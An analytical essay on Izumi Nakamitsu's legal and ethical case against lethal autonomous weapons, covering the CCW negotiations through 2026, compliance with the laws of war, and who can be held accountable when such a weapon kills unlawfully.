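# Izumi Nakamitsu's legal and ethical case against weapons that select targets without human control

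## What has Nakamitsu said about autonomous weapons, and on whose behalf?

Izumi Nakamitsu, a Japanese United Nations official, became the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs in May 2017. Her post covers all weapons, including lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. She has argued for years that people should keep control of those decisions, for three kinds of reason. The weapons may violate international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought. When one of them kills unlawfully, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible. And it may be wrong to let a machine make a decision about a person's life, regardless of the law.

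### The office

The High Representative, an Under-Secretary-General, runs the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and answers to the Secretary-General, who has been António Guterres since January 2017. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Global Peace and Security*, an interview with the *Journal of International Affairs*, Nakamitsu (2019) said the office mainly watches for the dangers of new technology but also promotes uses of it that help disarmament. Nakamitsu's background was in refugee work, peacekeeping and crisis response, and in *Making sure AI is harnessed for good*, a 2018 AI for Good article, Nakamitsu admitted to having started the job "not well-versed in the nuances of AI".

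The office also works for the member states. In *Navigating the Future of Warfare*, an autumn 2024 interview with Envoy Magazine, Nakamitsu said that at the UN "decision making always rests with the governments". Some of those governments want a ban on autonomous weapons and some of the best armed do not, and the High Representative needs both groups to stay in the talks. Governments can be sensitive to criticism. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Russian delegation warns that its consent to the rules of procedure will lapse if non-governmental participants make accusations against states. A UN official who criticized particular governments there would make the chair's job harder.

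Nakamitsu sometimes asserts a view outright, sometimes reports what Guterres thinks, and sometimes describes a consensus that seems to be forming among states. Only the outright assertions are good evidence of what Nakamitsu is personally prepared to defend.

### The weapons and the treaty

These weapons have no agreed legal definition. The most useful definition for following the argument comes from Neil Davison, a policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, in a chapter of *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (UNODA, 2017). He defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon with "autonomy in its critical functions", meaning that it can both select targets (search for, detect, identify and track them) and attack them without human intervention.

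Some weapons already in service meet that test. The usual example is a missile-defence system. Once its crew switches it on, its sensors pick out incoming missiles and its software fires interceptors, with no time for anyone to approve each shot. Loitering munitions, which are flying bombs that circle over an area until they dive onto something, are harder to classify. They meet the definition only if they select their own targets, rather than having a person choose from a video feed. Whoever launches a munition that selects its own target may not know what it will hit, or when. Davison raises this worry about any mobile weapon that searches a wide area for a long time without supervision.

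The definition covers both the missile-defence system and the self-targeting munition, and Davison says it is not meant to settle which weapons are lawful. Opposing "autonomous weapons" in this sense would mean opposing equipment that navies and armies have relied on for years. The dispute is over how much human control (people's ability to understand, limit and stop a weapon's use of force) each use requires. Autonomous weapons are also a different subject from military artificial intelligence. Nakamitsu told Envoy Magazine that AI could enable autonomy in a weapon, but that a designer could build an autonomous weapon without it.

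Governments discuss this mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties in 2026 that restricts weapons likely to cause needless suffering or to strike civilians indiscriminately. Informal talks on autonomous weapons began there in 2014. In December 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Talks planned for earlier that year did not take place because several states, chiefly Brazil, had failed to pay their dues. Since 2023 the group's task has been to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning that the experts may write down what a treaty could contain without conceding that there should be one. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block them.

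### From concern to consensus, 2017–2018

On 22 May 2017, three weeks after becoming High Representative, Nakamitsu sent a letter on behalf of Guterres in reply to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups that wants a ban. The passages from the letter in Stop Killer Robots' *Concern from the United Nations* (2017) express worry that the technology might "outpace normative deliberations" and hope that states would reach a shared understanding, but they do not endorse a ban.

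On 7 June Nakamitsu addressed the AI for Good summit in Geneva, this time as Guterres's personal representative, according to the captions of ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017). Nakamitsu pointed out that no multilateral standards governed military uses of AI, and predicted that autonomous weapons would spread. In Nakamitsu's view, states should decide what degree of human control was acceptable and whether they needed a treaty to secure it. Nakamitsu also called human dignity and human security "essential" to the discussion. Nakamitsu therefore invoked dignity from the start, but as a principle to guide the talks and not yet as a reason to prohibit anything.

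In November 2017, Nakamitsu wrote a short foreword to the UNODA collection that sets out both the legal and the ethical case. Nakamitsu wrote that the weapons could "seriously test existing legal frameworks" by making it harder to attribute an attack and to hold someone accountable for it. Nakamitsu also asked, without answering, whether we are comfortable outsourcing life-and-death decisions to machines and what that would imply about the value we place on human life. Nakamitsu was firmest about the engineering, writing that nothing technical stood in the way of deploying these weapons and that autonomous systems were already at work in limited settings such as the open sea, generally far from civilians.

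The obstacle was "arguably" a matter of norms. Nakamitsu reported that there "appears to be an emergent consensus" that decisions to select and engage targets should not be "entirely delegated to machines". This is a cautious claim about other people's opinions. The word "entirely" also leaves room for partial delegation. A government could have officers approve a category of target, let software find the individual targets, and still plausibly say that it had not delegated the decision entirely.

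Nakamitsu's security worries are separate from the legal and ethical ones because they would remain even if the weapons obeyed every rule. The foreword warns that autonomous weapons may lower the barriers to using force and may appeal to "unsophisticated and unscrupulous non-State actors". In the 2018 article Nakamitsu compared the competition for leadership in AI to the space race, feared it would become an arms race, and also warned of hacking and miscalculation. By 2024 the emphasis had moved to price. Nakamitsu told Envoy Magazine that cheap drones had almost become "a weapon of choice", that African states feared above all that rebels, terrorists and criminal networks would get autonomous ones, and that the Geneva talks gave the prospect little attention. Rebels do not sign treaties, but a ban might still shrink the supply that reaches them. It would also leave governments free to build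 defences, as Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for such a treaty, argued in Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons*.

Anja Kaspersen, the director of UNODA's Geneva branch, delivered remarks from Nakamitsu to the expert group in April and August 2018, according to UNODA's list of statements. Nakamitsu revealed more about remedies in an article for general readers that year. Nakamitsu listed possible responses, from industry codes of conduct through transparency measures to, "if necessary, legally binding instruments", and asked only that governments examine each of them properly. On the law, Nakamitsu asked how states could ensure that the weapons were used in full compliance with humanitarian and human rights law, which leaves open the possibility that they could.

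By the December 2018 interview, Guterres had gone much further. The interviewer quoted the Secretary-General as recently telling the General Assembly that machines with the power to take human life were "morally repugnant", and asked whether an arms race was coming. Nakamitsu replied that she was personally "hopeful" that humans could still keep control over weapons and the use of force. She said Guterres had "taken a very strong position" and wanted a ban, which several states and many researchers supported. She acknowledged that there were "of course other views", but said there was "certainly an emerging consensus" on the importance of human control.

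Nakamitsu's wording went from "appears" to "certainly" in thirteen months, but the surer wording applied to the weakest of the three claims, that human control is important, which almost anyone can accept. She neither repeated "repugnant" nor called for the ban in the first person. An Under-Secretary-General who sets out the Secretary-General's policy without reservation is normally taken to support it, so these omissions shouldn't be read as dissent. Still, the demand for a ban in the interview is Guterres's, and quoting it as Nakamitsu's own would be inaccurate.

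### A firmer remedy, 2023–2026

The *New Agenda for Peace*, a 2023 policy paper from Secretary-General Guterres, asked states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026 that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Nakamitsu spoke about the subject to parliamentarians that October, in *Izumi Nakamitsu’s video message to the 147th Assembly of the Inter-Parliamentary Union* (2023), and to a regional conference on autonomous weapons the following April, in *High Representative Nakamitsu’s video remarks* (2024).

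The clearest change came in Vienna on 29 April 2024, at a conference that drew more than 900 representatives from 140 countries. Six years earlier, binding law had been the last item on a list of options, but Nakamitsu now said that "voluntary measures would not be sufficient" to ensure human control. Computer Weekly paraphrased Nakamitsu as saying that any legal instrument had to prohibit full autonomy and regulate everything else, from the way a weapon selects targets to the length of its deployment.

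Nakamitsu was diplomatic about how to reach that goal. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) places Aguirre on the same panel. Aguirre called the convention's process "a dead end" and wanted the General Assembly to negotiate a treaty instead. Nakamitsu blamed a lack of political will among the major military powers, their distrust of multilateral talks, and disagreement over definitions, without criticizing the convention or naming a country.

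The Envoy Magazine interview a few months later contains both the strongest moral language and the most candid forecast. Nakamitsu said that algorithms cannot take on ethics or responsibility, and that delegating decisions about whether human beings live or die is "a moral line that we as humankind should not cross". This is Nakamitsu's own assertion, not attributed to the Secretary-General or to a consensus. Nakamitsu was discussing AI in the command of nuclear weapons, after the interviewer asked whether an appeal to responsibility was enough, given how little it had done about those weapons. The sentence is general enough to cover a drone that picks out a soldier, and it would be odd to accept it for one case and reject it for the other, but Nakamitsu was not talking about drones. On the 2026 deadline, Nakamitsu first gave Guterres's position. When the interviewer then asked whether the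 treaty might come later, Nakamitsu answered "Probably not", meaning that it would probably not arrive on time.

In that interview, Nakamitsu described Guterres's proposal as a ban on those weapons "that we already know cannot be used in accordance with" humanitarian law, which is narrower than the ban on full autonomy reported from Vienna. The wider ban would also cover a fully autonomous weapon that complied with the law, if anyone ever built one, so it needs some justification beyond compliance. The Vienna wording is a journalist's summary and may have lost a qualification, but a treaty would have to settle whether the ban covers such a weapon.

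In October 2025, Nakamitsu helped launch a report from a commission on responsible military AI, which had grown out of a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. Nakamitsu (2025), in *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission*, praised the report's "critical guardrails" and listed its red lines, the first of which was a prohibition on using AI to select and engage targets autonomously. Nakamitsu was commending a red line that the commissioners had set, not proposing one. The remarks then addressed nuclear weapons much more directly, urging states to use every available forum to deal with the "alarming" prospect of combining them with AI.

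In 2026, the final year of the expert group's mandate, Nakamitsu addressed both of its sessions by video, the first on 2 March (UNODA, *High Representative Izumi Nakamitsu Delivers a Video Message*, 2026). That week, by Varella's count in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (2026), the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70. The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

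The second message opened the final session on 31 August, when the chair introduced Nakamitsu as High Representative. Nakamitsu spoke of compliance with humanitarian law and of accountability, warned that "the window for effective international action is narrowing", and asked delegates for consensus on a set of elements that could serve as "a solid foundation for future decisions". The message does not mention dignity, repugnance, human control, the 2026 deadline or the Secretary-General's call for a ban.

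I think this more likely reflects Nakamitsu's audience than a retreat, although the timing is consistent with a retreat. She had spoken of a moral line to a magazine, and of insufficient voluntary measures to a conference that was not negotiating anything. In Geneva, she was addressing governments that each held a veto, one of which had refused in March to accept the term "human control", but they already agreed on humanitarian law. The group later adopted its final report by consensus, according to United Nations (2026).

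## Could such weapons obey the laws of war?

Nakamitsu's remarks on the law are brief. In the 2018 AI for Good article, she only raised the question of compliance with humanitarian and human rights law. In August 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, she told governments that technology must "not outpace the protections that international humanitarian law is intended to guarantee". She did not explain on either occasion which rule a machine would break, or how. Neil Davison explains this in his chapter of the 2017 UNODA collection, drawing on positions the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had already published.

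Davison starts from the agreed point that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general rules cover them like any others. Those rules bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack, and they cannot hand their duties to a computer program. Strictly speaking, then, people rather than weapons obey or break the law, so the people using a weapon must still be able to make the judgements that the law requires of them. Davison sees a legal problem wherever a weapon's design, performance or use gets in the way of those judgements.

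### What a commander has to judge

Under the rule of distinction, commanders may aim attacks only at combatants and military objects, not at civilians. Recognizing a tank or a uniform is not enough to follow this rule, because the law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, and they may look much like soldiers who are still fighting. An object's status can also change. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to purely civilian use. A weapon could identify that bus correctly and still hit a civilian object if the bus is back in civilian use when the strike lands.

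Proportionality rules out attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Whoever decides on an attack has to make that comparison for it beforehand. Software might estimate how many people are standing near a target. The military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a tank that is advancing on a bridge may bring a large advantage, while destroying the same model in a repair yard may bring very little. There is also no agreed way to weigh military advantage against civilian lives.

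The duty to take precautions continues after the decision to attack. Those in charge must check targets, reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Somebody therefore has to watch the attack and be able to stop it. Davison notes that with some weapons that shoot down rockets and mortar shells, an operator can view a projectile on a screen while it is in the air and call off the shot.

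Suppose a commander sends out a drone with no communication link to search a whole district for armoured vehicles for six hours. At launch, the commander does not know which vehicle the drone will attack, when it will attack, or who will be standing nearby. The commander can apply distinction only to a type of object, and cannot tell whether a particular crew has surrendered. The commander also cannot weigh the harm from a particular attack against its advantage. Nobody can cancel the attack if a school bus pulls up beside the target.

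Davison does not call such a weapon unlawful, but says its use raises questions about whether the commander can comply with the law. That caution seems right, because over a stretch of sea empty of civilians, a commander could judge all the possible attacks together in advance and be fairly sure whether they would be lawful. How much judgement the commander loses depends on the limits set before launch: the kind of target, the munition, the surroundings, the area, the duration, and whether anyone supervises. Missile-defence weapons are the easy case, because they stay in one place, do one task against one kind of target, and have an operator who can switch them off.

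### Reviewing a weapon before its first use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges the states that have joined it to review the legality of new weapons. The review is meant to catch unlawful weapons before commanders receive them. According to Davison, reviewers ask whether their forces could use the weapon lawfully in all the circumstances in which they intend and expect to use it. They check it against bans on particular weapons and against general rules, such as the one protecting civilians from indiscriminate effects.

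Reviewers of a rifle can leave most of the judgement to the soldier who aims it. The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge the attack earlier, so reviewers need far more confidence about what will happen after activation. Davison divides this confidence into predictability and reliability. Predictability means knowing how the weapon will function in given circumstances and with what effects, and reliability means knowing how consistently it will function as intended. Testers would have to establish both for every foreseeable use. This is even harder if the software keeps learning, because the weapon in the field may no longer behave like the one the lawyers approved. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026), a study for the Dutch think tank HCSS, calls for continuous legal review of systems that have been materially modified. That would help with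 planned updates, but less with a weapon that adapts during a mission.

Even a weapon that never changes can pass its tests and then prove disastrous, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that a weapon correctly flags 95% of the military vehicles it sees as targets, and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones. The weapon and its error rates are the same in every row of this table:

| Military vehicles present | Civilian vehicles present | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of targets |
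|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 400 | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 20 | 100% |

In general, with M military and C civilian vehicles present, the civilian share of the targets is 0.05C / (0.95M + 0.05C). This share exceeds one half when there are more than 19 civilian vehicles for every military one. To bring the share on the crowded road back to 5%, engineers would have to cut false alarms twentyfold, from 5% of civilian vehicles to 0.25%. The last row shows the same road after the military column has left, when the weapon still selects targets but all of them are civilian vehicles.

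This is why limits on area, time and target type matter. An area limit keeps the weapon off the crowded road. A time limit makes it more likely that the column is still there when the weapon arrives. Restricting the weapon to tanks would directly reduce false alarms, because few civilian vehicles resemble tanks. A reviewer cannot tell from the 95% and 5% figures alone whether using the weapon would be lawful. The reviewer also has to know where the force will use it, and a commander has to keep its use to those places.

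### The Red Cross proposal on unpredictable weapons

Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, told reporters in August 2026 that the ICRC wanted to prohibit two categories of autonomous weapons rather than all of them (Larson, 2026, *World must rein in autonomous weapons*). The first is weapons that target people, where much of the case is ethical. The second is "unpredictable autonomous weapons", whose operators cannot adequately anticipate the effects of the force they use.

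The legal reasoning follows from Davison's. People who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot apply distinction or proportionality to it, so using it amounts to an indiscriminate attack, which the law already forbids. In its working paper, the ICRC defended a draft provision against using autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate *and limit* as humanitarian law requires. The requirement to limit effects is essential because harm can be predictable and still unacceptable. With the weapon in the table, for example, anyone who knows the traffic can work out beforehand that half its targets on the crowded road will be civilian.

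The ICRC also wanted governments to restore a rule from earlier drafts that would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. Unlike the bus, such objects rarely become civilian between launch and impact. The rule is meant to prevent unlawful attacks, but it would also rule out some that are lawful and militarily useful. For example, an autonomous weapon could no longer attack a civilian lorry carrying ammunition, even though the lorry's use makes it a lawful target.

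### Could machines comply better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in the same UNODA collection that autonomous robots may eventually comply with the laws of war better than human soldiers do. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure what it is looking at, even if it is destroyed as a result. It may have better sensors than a person, and could combine information from many sources before using force. It feels no fear or anger. Designers could also prevent scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites this as a likely factor when the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their violations, and knowing this might make the soldiers behave better.

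Arkin has worked on a possible mechanism called the "ethical governor", software that blocks an attack if it would break a prohibition taken from humanitarian law or the rules of engagement, or if no human commander has ordered it. The objection is moral as well as technical, because if a machine would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced, a government that refused to use it would be accepting more civilian deaths.

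Arkin doesn't claim that such machines exist. The chapter concedes that legal and ethical rules are abstract, open to interpretation and sometimes in conflict, and that research was at a very early stage. In 2017, Arkin thought battlefield use was probably "a decade or two away", or between 2027 and 2037.

One reply is that most of these benefits do not require the machine to choose the target. A remotely operated robot is just as expendable, and its operator, at a safe distance, has less cause for fear. Better sensors and faster analysis can inform a person who then decides. Autonomy is harder to replace when communications fail or events move too fast for people, and Arkin gives both as reasons military robots are becoming more autonomous. The comparison with soldiers is most relevant in those cases.

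Paul Scharre, a security analyst who also contributed to the volume, argues that machines fail differently from people. Scharre grants that a machine that does exactly what its programmers told it to do might be more predictable than a soldier. But such systems can be "brittle", performing a task very well until the context changes and then failing to adapt. Copies of the same software also fail in the same way, perhaps at the same time, and a malfunctioning weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Weapons with a low average error rate could therefore still carry a small chance of a very large massacre. Scharre based the claim that machines cannot understand a commander's intent on the artificial intelligence of 2017, and it is now dated, but the concern about shared faults still applies because better software is also used in identical copies.

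Battlefield experience does not yet settle the matter. Larson reported in August 2026 that, according to experts, no one had confirmed the use of a fully autonomous weapon directly against people. Without such cases, nobody can compare the weapons' record with that of soldiers on the most important point, which is telling a fighter from a civilian or from someone who is surrendering. The weapons that Al-Monitor (2026) mentions in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza are AI-assisted and semi-autonomous, so a wrongful strike could be the fault of the software, the user, or both. Gisel told Larson and other reporters that forces were already using autonomous weapons, in broader environments, and that this increased the risk to civilians. The arithmetic above supports the concern, but Gisel was describing greater exposure to error rather than a measured error rate. Arkin's forecast is not based on field measurements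 either.

### Is the existing law enough?

Russia and the United States are among the governments that oppose a binding instrument because they think existing law suffices, according to Al-Monitor. In September 2026, Russia's delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate also believed, much as Arkin does, that autonomous weapons had big advantages that could reduce harm.

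The legal half of this position is stronger than campaigners sometimes admit. If nobody can use a weapon lawfully, using it is already illegal, so a treaty that banned only such weapons would add little. In 2024, Nakamitsu told Envoy Magazine that Guterres's proposed ban would cover only those weapons.

Governments may agree on a rule and still apply it differently. Each state reviews its own weapons, so two states could examine the same drone and reach opposite conclusions. Austria warned the same United Nations meeting about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A rule that allowed autonomous weapons to attack only warships and radars, or that set a time limit on their use, would be much easier to apply, and other governments could more easily point to a breach. This is a good argument for new rules, but it does not show that the weapons cannot be used lawfully.

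### What governments agreed in September 2026

Delegates' statements about the report that the expert group adopted on 4 September suggest why EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". The report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. It also includes a working definition of the weapons it covers. According to the United Nations transcript, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained before the adoption that this definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A particular enemy formation picked out by officers counts as a specific group of targets, but if officers approve only a category, such as armoured vehicles, and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system is still a lethal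 autonomous weapon.

The final text requires control less strictly than the drafts did. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty praised a draft paragraph that listed limits on target type, time, space and the number of engagements. She also asked delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In the final phrase, "human" qualifies only "judgment". The new word order may have made the text easier to accept for the United States, which had rejected the term "human control" in March.

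Human Rights Watch (2026) attributes the weakening to changes that Russia, the United States and others insisted on. The adopted version leaves out design and development, and refers only to humanitarian law where earlier drafts had covered international law generally. It therefore omits human rights law, which was half of what Nakamitsu asked about in 2018. It also omits the references to explainability and traceability, and to predictability and reliability, which are the core of Davison's legal test. In den Bosch described what remains as a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and "anticipated effects" in different circumstances. A reviewer could still cite that requirement to demand figures like those in the table, but the wording does not specify how good the figures must be.

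Before joining the consensus, Türkiye said it understood "control and human judgment" to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control over a weapon, according to the United Nations transcript. It added that states should carry out legal reviews according to their own obligations, which in its case do not include Additional Protocol I. Russia told the later meeting that human control was important for compliance, and that each state should decide what form it takes.

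## Who would answer for an unlawful killing by a machine?

Nakamitsu's claim about accountability is modest. In the 2017 foreword to the UNODA collection, she wrote only that autonomous weapons "could" pose "novel challenges for attribution and accountability". In the December 2018 interview, she said that increasing autonomy "raises questions about human accountability for the use of force". The interview remark covers more weapons, because a weapon can become more autonomous long before it selects its own targets. She did not say on either occasion that an accountability gap, in which a weapon kills unlawfully and no person can fairly be held responsible, was unavoidable.

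Attribution means establishing who or what caused a death, and accountability means making someone answer for it through prison, dismissal or compensation. Either can happen without the other. Investigators may work out exactly how a weapon came to kill someone but find nobody to charge, while a family may know which army should compensate them but never learn what went wrong.

### An ambulance that nobody chose

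Suppose an army launches an autonomous drone to attack armoured vehicles on a ten-kilometre stretch of road. Lawyers have reviewed the weapon, it did well in tests, and reconnaissance that morning found no civilian traffic. The operator limits the mission to forty minutes. After half an hour, the software classifies an ambulance as an armoured personnel carrier, and the drone destroys it, killing the driver, a medic and two patients. The laws of war protect ambulances, but nobody involved in the attack wanted to hit one or knew one was there.

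If both armies fly drones over the road, investigators first have to find out whose drone it was. Then they have to find out why it struck. Mud may have covered the red cross, jamming may have pushed the drone off course, or someone may have loaded the wrong target profile. Investigators might be able to identify the drone from its wreckage, but they need records to explain why it classified the target as it did.

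Governments discussed such records in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. The British delegate pointed out that "traceable" is a technical term for the ability to reconstruct a system's data and decision logic, and does not usually refer to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed that states "should retain records such as operational logs" so that they could review what a weapon had done. Negotiators dropped the references to traceability during the final negotiations, Human Rights Watch noted. This part of the problem is more political than technical, because a drone can record a strike more fully than a frightened soldier will remember it, but the army that holds the recording may have good reason not to share it.

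### The operator and the commander

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against medical transports. The accused must usually have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The operator did not mean to hit an ambulance and had no reason to expect it, so the charge fails.

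Some courts have accepted less. In *Galić* (2003), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Under that standard, an operator might be guilty if they knew that the drone often mistook vans for troop carriers and launched it over a busy road anyway. But this drone had done well in testing, and the road had looked empty.

A small risk per launch can add up to a large one for an army. Suppose each launch carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of destroying a protected vehicle, such as an ambulance, and the army makes 2,000 launches in a year. The chance of at least one such strike is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. The ministry that bought the drones could therefore be fairly confident that it would happen, even though no operator expected it on any particular day. Criminal courts judge one defendant's state of mind at a time,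 so they are badly suited to harm of this kind.

The commander who ordered the attack faces the same test of intent and knowledge, with the same result. Prosecutors can also use command responsibility, under which commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes, or were about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) says this doctrine helps give victims of traditional warfare a route to a remedy, and argues that autonomous weapons obscure it by dividing up the decision.

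A more basic difficulty is that command responsibility requires human subordinates who commit a crime. A drone cannot form an intention, so it commits no crime for the commander to prevent, and in this case the operator has not committed one either. The doctrine would still apply to a commander who ignored reports that operators were knowingly sending drones against hospitals. Military law also has lesser charges, such as dereliction of duty, which could apply to a commander who had skipped the reconnaissance, but this commander carried it out.

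### The programmer and the manufacturer

A programmer who secretly wrote the software to attack ambulances could be guilty of committing or assisting a war crime, but one who made an honest mistake could not, because carelessness does not meet the test of intent and knowledge. There may also be no identifiable mistake when one team chose the training images, another company built the camera, and a third fitted the parts together. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, add the problem of emergent behaviour, in which the parts of a complex system interact in ways that nobody programmed and that may be hard to explain afterwards. They warn that such behaviour in battle-management software could lead to inaccurate targeting.

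Product liability looks more promising because in many countries a company must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody can prove that the company was careless. But the victims' families would still have to show a defect. If the manufacturer told the army that the drone would misidentify one vehicle in a thousand, and the army accepted that, the drone that hit the ambulance may have worked as promised.

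American law further protects the industry. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor can escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Families of passengers on the airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's air-defence system. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims because they arose from combat. The *Vincennes* had a human crew, so this obstacle already exists for crewed weapons and would remain without a crew.

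### The state

The case against the state is the strongest. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if nobody has identified a guilty soldier. Additional Protocol I also requires a party to a conflict to pay compensation, where the case demands it, for violations of the laws of war. If a state's army launched the drone, its government cannot avoid responsibility for the strike by blaming the software.

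The claimant must still show that the killing was unlawful. If the people who planned the attack took every feasible precaution, their government will argue that the strike was a reasonable mistake and broke no rule. Lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake excuses a state. If it does, the four deaths in the ambulance case were not unlawful killings, so there is no accountability gap as defined above, even though nobody owes the families anything.

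Even a valid claim may not be heard in court. In Germany's case against Italy, the International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that a state is immune in another state's courts from claims over what its armed forces did in an armed conflict. Families usually depend on their own government to negotiate for them. In the airliner case, negotiation eventually led the United States to agree in 1996 to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims, though it did not admit legal liability.

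### Sparrow's argument

The best-known argument that the gap is real is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 article *Killer Robots*. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it acts for its own reasons rather than its programmers'.

Sparrow starts from the premise that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, then considers who that might be. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft would sometimes choose badly, and the more it learns from experience, the less its choices are theirs. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander's order did not determine the target. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Since this leaves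 nobody to hold responsible, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

This is a moral argument, so changing the law would not answer it. A legislature could make commanders guilty of whatever their drones did, but Sparrow would reply that it was unfair to punish them.

The argument also concerns only machines that have reasons of their own, in Sparrow's sense. The drone that hit the ambulance had none. It compared a camera image with a target profile and wrongly found a match. A missile-defence system has no such reasons either, and hardly anyone thinks its crew is blameless just because the software chooses the targets. Extending Sparrow's conclusion to weapons like these means relying on their unpredictability rather than on their having minds of their own.

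### The objections, and how far they go

Critics of Nakamitsu's argument can respond that launching a weapon whose effects one cannot foresee is itself blameworthy. Michael Schmitt, an American military lawyer, argued in a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons that commanders answer for the decision to launch them in a particular environment, as they do with any weapon. Developers answer for designing systems meant to break the law, and states answer for their armed forces' unlawful use of them. On this view, even if nobody chose to hit an ambulance, someone is responsible for having chosen to use the drone on that road at that hour.

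Assigning responsibility at launch covers many of the worst cases, such as an officer who sends an untested weapon into a city or a minister who approves a weapon after reading its test results. It doesn't cover the commander who had good evidence that the drone suited the task. The remaining gap in responsibility is limited to cases in which everyone behaved reasonably and the weapon still killed the wrong people.

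Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior person could volunteer in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon did. Navies do something similar when they remove a captain whose ship ran aground while the captain was asleep. This seems fair if the penalty is losing a command. It is much harder to justify a prison sentence for something the volunteer could not have prevented, and prison is the punishment people usually have in mind for war crimes.

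The hardest objection for Sparrow is that ordinary weapons also kill the wrong people without anyone being guilty of a crime. In October 2015 an American gunship crew mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, and its investigators found no war crime because the crew had not known they were firing on a hospital. If a death for which nobody is criminally guilty makes a weapon impermissible, then gunships are impermissible too, and so is any guided bomb that might malfunction.

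A defender of Sparrow can answer that people at Kunduz made particular mistakes, and that their superiors could identify and discipline them. A jammed fin differs from both cases because no army fits fins to a bomb to replace somebody's judgement. An army that lets software select targets removes the person who would have had to look at the ambulance and decide, and who could have answered for a bad decision. Sparrow's defender can fairly object if a government removes that person and then pleads that nobody was at fault. But that objection is against the government, which can still be called on to answer it.

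Sparrow therefore seems right about guilt in a narrow class of cases, but wrong if the claim is that nobody at all can answer for these deaths. A state's liability is a poor substitute for guilt in one respect, because taxpayers bear the cost and the officials who chose the weapon may feel little pressure to choose better next time. A person's admission of the wrong may also matter to the families, a concern that belongs to the argument from dignity. Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, accepted in *War Torts* (2016) that autonomous weapons could cause serious violations without anyone intending them. She concluded that states should develop a form of liability that makes them pay for such violations without having to convict anyone.

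### A rule that accountability stays with people

In 2019, the expert group adopted eleven guiding principles, which the parties to the convention endorsed. One is that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for accountability through a responsible chain of human command and control.

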